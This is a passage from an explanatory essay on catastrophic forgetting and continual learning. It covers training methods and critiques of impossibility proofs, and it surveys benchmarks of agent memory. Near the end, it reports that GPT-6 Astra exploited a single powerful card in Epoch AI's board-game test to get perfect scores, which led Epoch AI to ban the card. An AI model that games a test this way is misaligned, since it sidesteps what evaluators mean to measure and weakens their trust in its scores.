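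Reinforcement learning keeps the divergence small because it strengthens answers the model already gives some of the time. Supervised training may instead push the model toward an answer it would hardly ever have produced, even when one of its usual answers would have been just as good. To test whether closeness was what mattered, Shenfeld and colleagues used supervised training on the correct labels nearest to the image network's original outputs. The network forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. The researchers don't know why a large shift damages old knowledge, or whether the same rule holds for the largest models.

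Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and for many tasks nobody can supply a good one. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to get a similar effect from worked examples, using one model as both teacher and student. The teacher receives a question with a worked answer, while the student receives only the question and writes its own response. Training moves the student's probability for each word towards the teacher's. The method relies on in-context learning, which can make the teacher far more capable than the student. In a test of tool use, the model solved 42% of the problems alone and all of them with a worked example in its input.

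A model with 7 billion weights learned three skills in turn with this method and kept the earlier ones. With supervised fine-tuning, it got worse at each skill once training moved on to the next. Shenfeld and colleagues also taught the model about natural disasters of 2025, which its original training data did not cover. After training with this method, it answered 89% of questions about them with every detail correct, compared with 80% after supervised fine-tuning. On questions that used the new facts indirectly, such as which countries had needed humanitarian aid, it scored 98%, compared with 80%.

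These gains required about 2.5 times as much computation and four times as much training time, and they depended on the model's size. With 3 billion weights, the method did worse than supervised fine-tuning on the chemistry questions. It did 4 points better with 7 billion weights and 7 points better with 14 billion. Some loss of earlier abilities remains, according to the paper's discussion of limitations, although its abstract describes the three skills as accumulating "without performance regression". *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) applies a similar technique to programming problems and reports a better balance between learning and forgetting than with a standard reinforcement learning method.

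### Changing fewer weights

Another way to protect old knowledge is to store each new fact in a small part of the network. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, built a model with 1.3 billion weights in which one layer is a memory with a million slots. Each piece of text reads only a small fraction of them. For every new fact, the software gives each slot a score:

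score = (slot's share of all reads for this fact) × log[(N + 1)/(n + 1)]

N is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text, here 1,000, and n is the number of those batches in which the model reads the slot. A slot that the model reads in almost every batch therefore scores close to zero. Training changes only the 500 highest-scoring slots and freezes the rest of the model.

Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one after another, then tested it on a separate set of general-knowledge questions. Its score fell by 89% after fine-tuning all the weights and by 71% with LoRA, a common method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. With the sparse method, the score fell by only 11%, and the model learned at least as many of the new facts.

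Later work partly supports this result. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to pretrained models and reports quick learning with minimal forgetting. Gupta, Shah and colleagues tested the method on a model with half a billion weights in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (2026). The model's score on a medical exam rose by 2.5 percentage points, and its results on two tests of older abilities changed by no more than about a point. Models trained with LoRA or full finetuning forgot more but also learned more, so some of the protection in this experiment may have come simply from learning less.

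One of the newest results points to a surprisingly specific source of forgetting. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, traced much of it to the weights that a language model uses to score each possible next word, in particular words that never occur in the new data. Most developers train with Adam, a form of gradient descent in which each weight's step is:

η m/(√v + ε)

Here m is a running average of the weight's gradient, v is a running average of the squared gradient and ε is a small constant. Because Adam divides by the usual size of the gradient, a weight with a tiny but steady gradient still changes by a full-sized step. The weights for a word absent from the new data have this kind of gradient, since every new example makes the word slightly less likely. A larger ε shrinks these steps.

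Han and colleagues raised ε for the output layer alone, which takes a single line of code. They tried this in eight settings, on models with 160 million to 12 billion weights. In the seven settings where training was stable, it removed between 39% and 68% of the forgetting without slowing the new learning. Adding replay raised this to 80% for one model that was learning Korean. Repairing the same weights after training recovered less than 5%. The fix applies only where the new data lack much of the model's vocabulary, but it shows that some forgetting comes from a detail of the optimiser.

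### Losing the ability to learn

A network that trains for a very long time may also become worse at learning new tasks, whether or not it remembers old ones. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. Dohare, Sutton and colleagues demonstrated it in *Nature* in 2024 by training a network on a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of image apart. They tested the network only on its current task, so forgetting could not affect the score. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a simple linear model's. Some units had stopped responding to any input, so they received no gradient and could not recover. Many weights had also grown large, so an update of a given size had less effect.

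The proposed remedy, continual backpropagation, adds one operation to ordinary training. The software keeps a running score of each unit's contribution, based on how active the unit is and how strong its outgoing connections are. Every so often, it resets a few of the lowest-scoring units with random input weights. Their outgoing weights start at zero so that the reset does not disturb the network's output. The software also protects these units from another reset until they have had time to become useful. This ensures that some units can always learn easily, and in the experiments the network kept its ability to learn over thousands of tasks.

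Even Sutton, who thinks that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence, does not regard forgetting as a permanent defect of neural networks. In Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. The 2024 experiments do not establish this, because they measured a different problem. Resetting idle units might even make forgetting worse, since an idle unit may hold a skill that the network will need later. With a good measure of usefulness, though, the software could also identify which units to protect. Sutton and Javed have a commercial interest in the claim, because they founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously.

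### Is forgetting a permanent limit?

The experiments count against the strongest form of the persistence premise, which is that nobody can remove this limit. Lin and colleagues taught the same facts to models of the same size, and the loss of older knowledge ranged from 11% to 89% depending on which weights they trained. Shenfeld and colleagues changed the amount of forgetting by changing only the source of the training examples. Developers already rely on control over forgetting when they train language models in stages, and they usually end up with a better model. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on human feedback, it limited the loss of earlier abilities by mixing in gradients from the pretraining data, which is a form of replay.

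None of this proves that a model could keep learning for years. The experiments on language models cover three skills, or about a thousand facts, and use models far smaller than the leading ones. Small losses also add up. If each round of training destroyed 1% of what a model still knew, and nothing restored it, only about 37% would be left after 100 rounds. Replay can restore old knowledge, but Lin and colleagues point out that the amount to replay grows as the model learns more. A sceptic can reasonably say that nobody has yet shown how to add knowledge to a large model indefinitely at an acceptable cost.

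The argument also depends on how much forgetting counts as the limit. A network of fixed size that keeps learning new things will probably always forget something, though this may not have been proved. But well-educated adults forget a great deal too, so a definition of AGI based on what they can do cannot require perfect memory. The necessity premise is much more plausible for forgetting so severe that a system never accumulates skills. The recent methods have reduced this kind of forgetting the most, though only in short sequences so far.

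## Has anyone proved that forgetting is unavoidable?

The researchers Alfredo Ibias and Ran Cheng each claim to have proved that forgetting is unavoidable. Ibias's proof contains an error. Cheng's proof supports only the weaker conclusion that a system with finite memory cannot keep an unlimited amount of unrelated material, which is also true of brains.

### Ibias's theorem

Ibias (2025), in *Optimisation Is Not What You Need*, sets out to prove that any method which learns by adjusting weights to minimise an error must forget catastrophically. Suppose that a network has learned a set of inputs L, and M(L) stands for its answers to them. It then trains on a new set L′ that has no inputs in common with L, after which its answers to the old inputs are M′(L). By Ibias's Definition 6, the network has forgotten catastrophically if

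M′(L) ≠ M(L)

This definition is far broader than the usual one, an abrupt and drastic loss, which Ibias also quotes. Under it, a network has catastrophically forgotten if later training changes even one answer in a million. The change can be an improvement, such as correctly reading a certain 7 that the network used to misread as a 1.

The argument rests on two theorems. Theorem 1 compares a network with weights w, which solve the old problem, and a network with weights w′, which solve a different one. It holds that the two networks give the same answers on both L and L′ if and only if w = w′. Theorem 3 is the conclusion, that a network trained on L and then on a different problem L′ must forget. Its proof runs:

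1. Suppose the network learns something from L′. Its answers on L′ change, so its weights must have changed, and w′ ≠ w.
2. Suppose its answers on L nevertheless stay the same.
3. By Theorem 1, that is possible only if w′ = w, which contradicts step 1. So the answers on L must have changed.

Step 3 does not follow, because Theorem 1 is about networks that agree on both sets, and step 1 assumes that these two disagree on L′. Step 3 requires the much stronger claim that different weights always give different answers to the old inputs. Ibias assumes this in the proof of Theorem 1, inferring that two networks differ on every input because they are different functions. But different functions often agree on some inputs. For example, x and x² are equal at 0 and 1.

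A model with two weights is enough to test the claim. Let its output be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and let both weights start at zero. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its input, so a weight whose input is 0 does not change. Training the model to output 1 for the input (1,0) therefore sets the weights to (1,0). The model then trains on one new example, without the old one.

| New example | Weights afterwards | Answer to the old input (1,0) |
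|---|---|---|
| (0,1) should give 2 | (1,2) | 1, as before |
| (1,1) should give 3 | (2,1) | 2, now wrong |

With the new input (0,1), the weights change and the model learns the new answer without losing the old one. Theorem 3 is therefore false, even by Ibias's strict definition. With (1,1), the model does forget, because both inputs use the first weight. But this forgetting is avoidable, since the weights (1,2) satisfy both examples, giving 1 for (1,0) and 3 for (1,1). With replay, training alternates between the old example and the new one, and the weights go from (2,1) to (1,1), (1.5,1.5), (1,1.5), (1.25,1.75) and on towards (1,2). Replay is still optimisation by the same gradient descent. Whether the model forgets depends on how much the tasks overlap and on the training procedure.

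Theorem 1 is also false as stated. If the model had a third input that was 0 in every example, the third weight could take any value without changing any of the answers.

Ibias uses Theorem 1 again to argue that no optimisation method can both fit its training data and give correct outputs for new examples. A model with one weight w and output wx is a counterexample. Trained to give 2 for input 1, it learns w = 2 and then correctly gives 4 for input 2.

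Someone might repair Theorem 3 for large networks. Most weights in a large network affect most of its outputs at least slightly, so training on anything new will shift nearly all the old outputs by a tiny amount. That may well count as unavoidable forgetting under Definition 6. But a system whose old answers shift in the sixth decimal place has lost no skill, so the necessity premise (that no system with the limit could be AGI) would then be false.

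Ibias also grants that two kinds of system forget nothing. One is a lookup table, because new entries don't change old ones, and the other is a set of connected networks that each learn a single task. Gradient descent can train such a set, so there would be a way around the limit even if the theorem were true. Ibias's preferred alternative stores a representation of every input. It learned to classify breast tumours with 95.32% accuracy, then learned to recognise diabetes, and still scored 95.32% on the tumours. Ibias explains that this is because the representations for the two tasks do not overlap. Rahman and colleagues proved that their networks, which do learn by gradient descent, forget nothing under much the same condition.

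### Lost information and changed answers

A useful definition has to separate losing information from changing one's mind. Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting is Everywhere*, propose a test that does this. The learner makes up new data from its own predictions and trains on them. Since these data contain nothing that the learner did not already believe, its predictions should stay the same on average. Sanati and colleagues measure forgetting by how far they move:

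Γ = D(q ‖ q*)

Here q is the learner's predictions before this training, q* is its average predictions afterwards, and D is a measure of the distance between them, such as the KL divergence.

Suppose a learner knows nothing about a coin's bias and has seen it land heads once. The standard rule in probability theory gives another head a probability of 2/3. Imagining that the next toss is a head would raise this to 3/4, and imagining a tail would lower it to 1/2. The weighted average is (2/3 × 3/4) + (1/3 × 1/2) = 2/3, the same as the original prediction, so the learner has lost nothing, although every toss changes its beliefs. Sanati and colleagues prove that exact Bayesian updating, the general form of this rule, always preserves the original prediction in this way. A learner's parameters can therefore change without it forgetting anything.

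Gradient descent failed the test in every deep learning setting that Sanati and colleagues tried, even when all the data came from one unchanging source. This is weaker evidence for the sceptics than it may seem, because the measure picks up small inconsistencies that need not reduce the network's skill, and the networks in these experiments learned fastest with a moderate amount of forgetting, not the minimum. Exact Bayesian updating, on the other hand, requires far too much computation for a large network. The researchers leave open whether any other useful learning rule passes.

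### What a learner has to remember

In the two-weight model, any weights on the line w₁ = 1 give the right answer to the first example, but the model keeps only one point on that line, (1,0). The example with input (1,1) is solved by any weights on the line w₁ + w₂ = 3, which crosses the first line at (1,2). A learner that stores the whole first line can find the crossing, but one that stores only (1,0) moves to the nearest point on the new line, (2,1).

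Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020) generalise this picture in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*. For each task, they consider the set of all weights that perform well enough on it. An optimal continual learner must always find weights that lie in every set so far, whatever tasks arrive. They prove that, under fairly mild conditions, such a learner needs perfect memory, meaning it can reconstruct at least one representative of every kind of solution that the past tasks have not ruled out. Otherwise, a future task might require the solution it had lost. Replay comes closest to perfect memory because the old examples define the old set of solutions. According to Knoblauch and colleagues, this explains why replay usually beats methods that only discourage changes to the weights.

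They also argue that the optimal learner's problem is NP-hard. This means, roughly, that no known method solves every case quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Their simplest illustration does not support this claim. It is a linear model whose error on each example must stay below a fixed limit, and a learner that keeps its old examples can solve it by linear programming, for which fast methods exist. The problem can be hard for neural networks, but so can training a network on a single task. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in the late 1980s that training a network of only three units is NP-hard, yet gradient descent now trains networks with billions of weights. If most computer scientists are right, NP-hardness rules out a fast method that always works, but not one that usually works.

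The most rigorous limit on memory comes from Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng (2022), in *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning*. They consider any learner at all, not just neural networks, that goes through k tasks once, in order, and must end up with an error of at most ε on each. They construct tasks for which the learner needs at least roughly

k × d × b / ε bits of memory

where d measures the complexity of the possible rules and b is the number of bits in one data point. The memory grows in proportion to the number of tasks, so in the worst case the learner saves nothing by using one memory for all of them.

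As an analogy for their construction, suppose a doorkeeper learns some valid ticket numbers for each of a thousand nights, one night at a time. Only then does the manager announce that tickets will be checked on just one night, the 417th, and that every ticket is valid on the others. The doorkeeper had to remember all thousand lists because any night might have been the one that mattered. Someone given all the information at once would need to remember only the list for night 417. The final rule is short, and learning it takes so much memory only because the information arrives in sequence.

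The memory needed falls sharply if the learner can go through the tasks more than once. Chen and colleagues give a method that makes c passes and whose memory grows as (k/ε)^(2/c) × d × b, ignoring smaller factors. If k/ε is a million, (k/ε)^(2/c) is a million with two passes but only 10 with twelve. They see this as encouraging for replay.

Chen and colleagues' lower limit applies to every learner, including people, so it does not count against neural networks in particular. It also concerns tasks designed to be as difficult as possible. They note that deep learning has already overturned earlier theoretical predictions about which problems would take too much computation to learn.

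### The impossibility triangle

Cheng, whose comparison of methods on handwritten digits the previous section described, also offers a general theorem. According to this "impossibility triangle", a network that learns by repeatedly updating its weights cannot have all three of these properties:

- it forgets nothing;
- it has no access to old data when it learns a new task;
- its size is fixed.

The proof is a matter of counting. A network with d weights, each stored with p bits of precision, can hold at most C = d × p bits. Suppose that each task requires at least R bits of information and that the tasks have nothing in common. Then K tasks require at least K × R bits, and the network cannot hold them all once

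K > C/R

This much is correct, but the argument doesn't depend on the ban on old data. A network of fixed size that saw all K tasks at once would have the same limit. The argument therefore shows only that a fixed-size network must forget something once K exceeds C/R, and gives no reason why it should forget anything below that number.

Cheng has another theorem to show that forgetting is inevitable. Let I(w; D₁) be the number of bits that the weights w carry about the data of the first task, and let w₁, w₂ and so on be the weights after each task. If the tasks are independent and the network cannot return to old data, then

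I(w_K; D₁) ≤ … ≤ I(w₂; D₁) ≤ I(w₁; D₁) ≤ C

Later training cannot add information about the first task, but the ≤ sign allows the amount to stay the same, so the network may keep all of it. This happens when the two-weight model learns from (0,1), because the first weight, which holds all the model's information about the old example, does not change.

Cheng's most specific claim concerns context signals, which are inputs that indicate which task the network is facing. If the signal can pass at most S bits to the weights, the claim is that

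forgetting ≥ (1 − S/log₂K) × the maximum

where the maximum is the forgetting of a network that remembers only its latest task. Without a signal, S is 0, and every method should forget as much as possible. Cheng's own results contradict this. Neither replay nor training the network to imitate its earlier outputs uses a context signal, yet they forgot only 12.5% and 54.8%, against 97.1% for plain training.

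One mistake in the proof is that Cheng drops a −1 from an intermediate formula on the grounds that this tightens the bound. Dropping it does make the bound stronger, but a stronger bound needs its own proof. With the −1 restored, five tasks without a signal would require at least (log₂5 − 1)/log₂4, or about 66%, of the maximum. That is about 64% forgetting, still more than either method showed, so the proof must contain another mistake. Cheng assumes that each set of weights suits one task and performs at chance level on the others, but one set can serve several tasks at once, as it did in the replay experiment.

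### How far away the capacity limit is

How soon K reaches C/R depends on how much a network can store. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues measured this in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) by training language models on random strings. These strings contain no patterns, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. As the researchers added strings, the amount stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the precision of each weight from 16 to 32 bits raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so nearly all the extra precision was useless for storage. Other measurements are lower. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites experiments with artificial facts that gave about 2 bits per weight, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 bits for small networks that memorised random labels.

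Even the lowest of these figures rules out Cheng's suggestion that the test network forgot because it had exhausted its capacity. At that figure, the network's 235,000 weights could hold roughly 190,000 bits, while memorising the labels of all 5,000 training images by rote would take about 17,000. Replay also did much better with a network of the same design.

The most useful estimate of how much people remember comes from the psychologist Thomas Landauer. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* explains that other estimates start from the number of synapses, between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵, although nobody knows how many of them contribute to memory. Landauer (1986) instead worked from how much people retain in experiments, and estimated about a billion bits over a lifetime, or about 125 megabytes. The table compares this figure with a model that has a trillion weights.

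| Bits per weight | Capacity of a trillion weights | Equivalent in human lifetimes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 trillion bits | 800 |
| 2 | 2 trillion bits | 2,000 |
| 3.6 | 3.6 trillion bits | 3,600 |

These numbers are rough, because Morris and colleagues list capacities only for models with at most about 7 million weights, and Landauer's figure probably misses much of what goes into physical skills. If every synapse stored one bit, a brain would hold more than the model. But a definition of AGI based on what people can do has to go by what they actually remember, which is what Landauer tried to estimate.

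Pretraining has also filled much of a model's space before it starts to learn on the job. If only a tenth of the space is still free, at 2 bits per weight, that leaves room for 200 lifetimes. By Cheng's formula, it would last for 200,000 tasks if each brought a million bits of entirely new material. Real tasks share a great deal, such as language, arithmetic and common sense, so most would need less than their full size.

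A model that tried to remember everybody it worked with would reach the limit much sooner. Landauer estimated that a person retains about 14 million bits a year. A model that retained this much from each of a million users would accumulate 14 trillion bits a year and fill even the largest capacity in the table within about three months. It would then have to grow, store things elsewhere or forget.

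People face the same choice, since a brain has a roughly fixed size and cannot access the raw data of its past. The necessity premise is therefore false for the only kind of forgetting that the counting argument makes unavoidable.

### Conditions under which forgetting vanishes

Others have proved results in the opposite direction. *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* (Taheri, Ghosh and Mazumdar, 2026) describes a case in which plain gradient descent learns a series of tasks with almost no forgetting, without replay or a penalty on weight changes.

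Each task is to sort points into two classes. The points of one class lie around two opposite centres, and those of the other class lie around another opposite pair, in an arrangement that no single straight cut can separate. The centres for different tasks lie at right angles to one another, like the inputs (1,0) and (0,1) in the two-weight model. If d is the number of inputs, n the number of examples per task, m the number of hidden units, η the step size and T the number of steps per task, then after K tasks the forgetting of task k is at most of the order of

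ηT√(K−k)/(d√n) + ηT√(K−k)/(d² × a power of log d) + η²T²K²/√m

More examples shrink the term with n in it, and a wider network shrinks the term with m. Both are needed, and the noise must also be low to keep the middle term small. When all these conditions hold, the total approaches zero as d grows, and so do the errors on new examples. Larger training sets for later tasks reduce the forgetting of earlier ones, because random noise that would push the weights in directions that matter for old tasks averages out over many examples.

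The conditions are very narrow:

- The network has a single hidden layer with a quadratic activation function, and its output weights never change.
- The tasks must not overlap, and their number may grow only very slowly with d.
- Training has to stop early, while the weights are still close to their random starting values. Such a network hardly forms any new features, which large language models certainly do.
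- The width m must grow as d⁸K⁴. For 10 inputs and 3 tasks, this already comes to about 8 billion hidden units, constants and logarithms aside.

Taheri and colleagues saw the same trends in experiments with networks of only 100 to 10,000 hidden units, and on small sets of images of digits and clothing. Forgetting still grew with the number of tasks and with longer training, and increasing the number of units from 1,000 to 10,000 made hardly any difference. They also proved that, under their conditions, a simple penalty on weight changes is equivalent to taking smaller training steps, so it offers no extra protection.

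The theorem therefore provides little evidence about whether a large language model could learn for years. But it does refute the claim that optimisation itself leads to catastrophic forgetting, because the network is an ordinary set of weights trained by ordinary gradient descent.

A newer result drops most of these conditions. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability*, derive upper limits on forgetting for networks of any design, provided that the error is a reasonably smooth function of the weights. For the training examples of an old task, their limit has the form

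forgetting ≤ −G + (βL²/2) × the sum of η² over all later steps

L limits how steep the error can be, and β limits how fast its slope can change. G is the sum, over all later training steps, of the step size times the product of the old and new tasks' gradients. That product also determines whether a single step helps or harms an old task. If G is large enough, the limit on forgetting is negative and performance on the old examples must improve, but if G is negative, the limit is too high to guarantee much. G depends on the tasks and on the course of training, so we cannot tell in advance from the theorem how much a large model will forget.

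## Can a system keep learning without changing its weights?

A system built around a neural network could keep learning by storing new knowledge outside the network's weights, even if the network forgot badly whenever those weights changed. This matters for the necessity premise, that no system with the limit could count as AGI, because the research on forgetting is about weights and most definitions of AGI are about what a whole system can do.

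The *Continual Learning Exam* puts the difference into a formula:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ is the model's weights, s is everything the system keeps outside them, such as notes, files and saved programs, and e is new experience. The update rule U can change θ, s or both. If the weights stay fixed, θₙ₊₁ = θₙ and all the learning goes into s. If such a system's notes improve its later work, it has learned something in the ordinary sense, and it cannot have overwritten an old skill in its weights.

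A sceptic therefore has to show that this kind of learning is too weak for AGI. The ten-ability test, on which GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, does not count notes. If AGI is defined by work or research, the answer depends on how well the substitutes for changing the weights perform.

### Context, notes and retraining

In-context learning is the quickest substitute for changing a model's weights. A language model computes each word using the earlier words in its input, so an example early in the input can change a later answer even though the weights stay the same. The research group Epoch AI describes a test of this from the Chinese company Tencent and Fudan University. The test gives models material that was not in their training data, such as fictional legal systems and invented game rules, and asks them to reason with it.

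The input has a maximum length, however, and a longer input takes more computation. When the input to an agent (a model that uses tools over many steps) approaches the maximum, the agent's software usually replaces the older history with a summary. This is called compaction, and it loses detail.

External memory removes the limit on length. Storage is cheap. If a system kept as much about each of a million users as Landauer thought a person retains in a year, it would need about 1.75 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard disk. It is harder to record the right things, find them again and use them well. *CLIN* (2023), from the Allen Institute for AI, describes an early agent that did this without changing its model's weights. It attempted tasks such as growing a plant in a simulated world, and updated its memory after each trial. On repeated trials it scored 23 points higher than Reflexion,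 an earlier agent that also reflected on its failures. Its memory also raised its first-attempt scores by 4 points in new environments and 13 points on new tasks.

Developers can also retrain the model from time to time on old and new data together. This does change the weights, but the old examples protect earlier knowledge, as in replay. Between retrainings, the system relies on its input and its notes.

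The drawback is that each retraining processes all the old data again. Suppose the original training data amount to 100 units and each month adds one more. Retraining from scratch every month for a year means processing 101 + 102 + … + 112 = 1,278 units to learn from 12 new ones. Retraining once, at the end of the year, takes 112. Continuing from the existing weights and mixing each new unit with one old unit takes only 24, but brings back some risk of forgetting. Developers may also lack permission to pool what their systems learn from different customers.

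### How much experience improves an agent's work

To find out how much agents learn in practice, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, wrote sequences of related problems in six domains: software repair, radio monitoring, disease forecasting, database queries, poker and sales forecasting. Each sequence has a hidden regularity, such as the layout of a database or the habits of a poker opponent, which an agent can discover only by working through the problems. The agent attempts them once with its history and once with a fresh start each time. The benchmark then calculates:

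gain = (average reward with history − average reward without) / (maximum reward − average reward without)

The denominator is the room for improvement, so an agent that already does well without any history is not penalised for having little left to learn.

In the database sequence, the agent answers 40 questions about product reviews in tables with obscure names. It can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and a correct answer earns 1 − (queries used)/15. One question is how many verified purchases there were in electronics. An agent with no history might need three queries to find the right table and column, which would earn 0.80. An agent that already knew them would need one query and earn 0.93. On this question alone, history would add 0.13 out of a possible 0.20, a gain of 67%.

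Real gains over all six domains were much smaller:

| Way of keeping experience | Model | Gain | Cost of one run over all six domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the input | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30 |
| Claude Code, a coding agent with automatic compaction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $39 |
| Mem0, which extracts and retrieves memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18 |
| Whole history in the input | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18 |
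| Notepad that the model edits | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $32 |
| ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $63 |
| Notepad that the model edits | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14 |

Plain in-context learning, with no special memory system, gave the best result. Asawa and colleagues conclude that it outperforms dedicated memory systems. It did outperform the notepad and ACE, but with GPT-5.4 its gain was practically the same as Mem0's. The top two systems are also too close to rank. Both have a gain of 24.1% on the leaderboard published with Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, though its figures differ slightly.

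Results varied widely between domains. Claude Code achieved 65% of the possible gain in sales forecasting and 44% in the database sequence. No system worked out the hidden regularity in the disease studies. At poker, keeping notes could worsen results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 won about 317 big blinds (the game's basic stake) over 120 hands when it played each hand afresh, but only 115 on average when it kept a notepad.

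Agents often held on to early mistakes even when feedback showed that their answers were wrong. The database sequence is designed to expose this. After question 20, the electronics table gains a new column with updated prices, but the old column stays in place. A query that worked before will still run but return an outdated price, so the agent has to notice that something it correctly learned is no longer true.

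Some agents made the opposite mistake and overreacted to the latest result. In one run of the sales task, an agent decided that it had previously predicted too many sales, then forecast nearly flat sales of a bed frame over five years. When its next score was slightly lower, it switched to forecasting growth of about 16% a year. In a disease study, an agent gave the same survival estimates for 28 of the 36 patient groups, ignoring relevant evidence from earlier studies.

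The gain measure shows that fixed-weight agents do learn, but the agents tested missed about three-quarters of the improvement available to them. Asawa and colleagues did not test any method that updates the weights, so their results cannot show whether such a method would have done better.

### Separating learning from ability

The exam behind the update formula is closer to professional work. It has 120 tasks from 89 occupational roles, each with five successive assignments. In one task, the agent maintains the design of a computer chip. It compares two versions of the design, diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts and tests the repairs, reviews the chip's security and documents the faults for customers. The agent's weights stay fixed, but its notes and skills carry over between assignments and between tasks.

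An agent must pass each level to reach the next. With one chance to revise after feedback, the best system, Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code, passed 47.7% of levels. It completed all five levels in 28 of the 120 tasks (23.3%).

The rules would produce a similarly steep fall from the first level to the fifth anyway, so the fall alone doesn't show a failure to learn. The table compares Opus 5 with an imaginary system that learns nothing and has a constant 75% chance of passing any level it reaches.

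| Level | Tasks in which Opus 5 passed | Imaginary system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.8% | 75.0% |
| 2 | 56.7% | 56.3% |
| 3 | 39.2% | 42.2% |
| 4 | 33.3% | 31.6% |
| 5 | 23.3% | 23.7% |
| Average | 47.7% | 45.8% |

Opus 5 may still have learned something, because later levels have longer checklists and learning may have made up for the greater difficulty. Completion rates reflect both what the agent learned and the ability it had at the start. The marking is also strict, since the agent must satisfy every requirement in a level, and levels have about 27 on average. An agent that met each requirement with 99% reliability would pass only about 76% of levels.

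The *Continual Learning Exam* acknowledges that measuring the effect of retained knowledge would require a matching run in which the agent loses its notes before each task. It does show that scores depend heavily on the software around the model, since the same six models completed an average of 28.2% of levels in one agent program, Hermes-Agent, and 16.8% in another, OpenClaw. Some of that difference may come from better tools or instructions rather than better learning.

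*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compared five agents with and without their history on short sequences of machine-learning problems, usually with 30 minutes for each. After a quarter of the time, the agents that kept their history were ahead by an average of 24 points on a 100-point scale. By the deadline, the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 ended with clearly better solutions when it kept its history, scoring 7.6 points higher. The other four agents' final scores changed by less than a point in either direction.

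Most of the early lead came from reaching a working solution sooner or starting with a better one. Experience did not generally make the agents better at improving a solution they already had. The strongest models may also have had less to gain, since they did well without any history. The sequences contained only three to five problems, too few to show whether the benefits would build up over a career. AgentCL, a 2026 benchmark by Shu and colleagues, tests memory in a similar way, using controlled sequences of coding, research and reasoning problems. Qin and colleagues cite it to support their point that retained experience does not necessarily help.

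### When a longer history makes things worse

If agents learned badly only because they ran out of input space, allowing longer inputs would fix the problem. Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) tested this in *No Reset* by giving agents up to 40 ordinary assistant and programming tasks in a single session. They compared each agent's results with those it got on the same tasks from a fresh start.

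At the normal input length, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about as well as with fresh starts, while DeepSeek v4 Pro lost 5.9 percentage points on average. All three models wrote much less, partly because they could reuse programs and knowledge from earlier tasks. But when Froger and colleagues let the programming sessions grow to as many as 900,000 tokens (word fragments) of raw history, every model scored 4 to 15 points below its fresh-start accuracy. Compaction was therefore not the main cause of the lost accuracy.

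A saved program can also preserve a mistake. One agent wrote a script that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped after 130, and it reused the script in later tasks without checking whether there were more. Across the three models, runs that used scripts with a fixed limit like this succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for runs whose scripts checked for missing records. The runs may have differed in other ways, so the limit may not explain the whole gap.

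Training can improve how a model uses its history. Froger and colleagues trained a smaller model with reinforcement learning in sessions that continued from a long record of earlier work, and rewarded it for success on later tasks as well as the current one. They then tested it on programming, which this training had not covered. Keeping its history lowered its accuracy by 6.0 points, compared with 21.9 points for a model trained on the same kind of data one task at a time. This training changed the weights, but developers can fix them again before deploying the model. Poor use of history therefore results at least partly from how a model is trained, which is evidence against treating it as a permanent result of fixed weights.

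### Newer models at an unfamiliar board game

Epoch AI tested models on Earthborne Rangers, a little-known board game in which a player explores a wilderness. In July 2026, its *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* reported no improvement over as many as 30 playthroughs, although the models could take notes. An experienced human achieved 20 of the 21 objectives, far more than any model.

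Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, by contrast, found that leading models were learning from practice by the end of the year. It compares a model's score when it gets ten playthroughs with its score when it gets only two, counting the better of the last two playthroughs in each case. In July the difference was around zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 5 more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two in one setting, and other leading models achieved 2 to 3 more. The weights were fixed throughout, so the gain from extra playthroughs had to come from the models' notes and the summaries of their earlier play.

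Total scores rose as well. Since the release of GPT-6 Astra, the best models have scored higher on average than the median human player and have sometimes matched the best human. The humans also had ten playthroughs in which to learn, but they were a small and varied group, with 13 people in the final data. Total scores also include any skill a model has before it starts to practise.

A single powerful card complicates the comparison. GPT-6 Astra exploited it to reach a perfect score in more than half of its attempts, according to Epoch AI's October report. The best human player had used the card too, but Epoch AI banned it because it let players avoid much of what the test was meant to measure. Astra's published score comes from games without the card.

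An outside audit in July also found that agents left contradictions in their notes and recorded mostly anecdotes instead of strategy. Epoch AI did not require the agents to tidy their notes because it considers doing so unprompted part of the ability being tested. The same models might therefore make larger gains with a better memory system.

### People learn from far fewer examples

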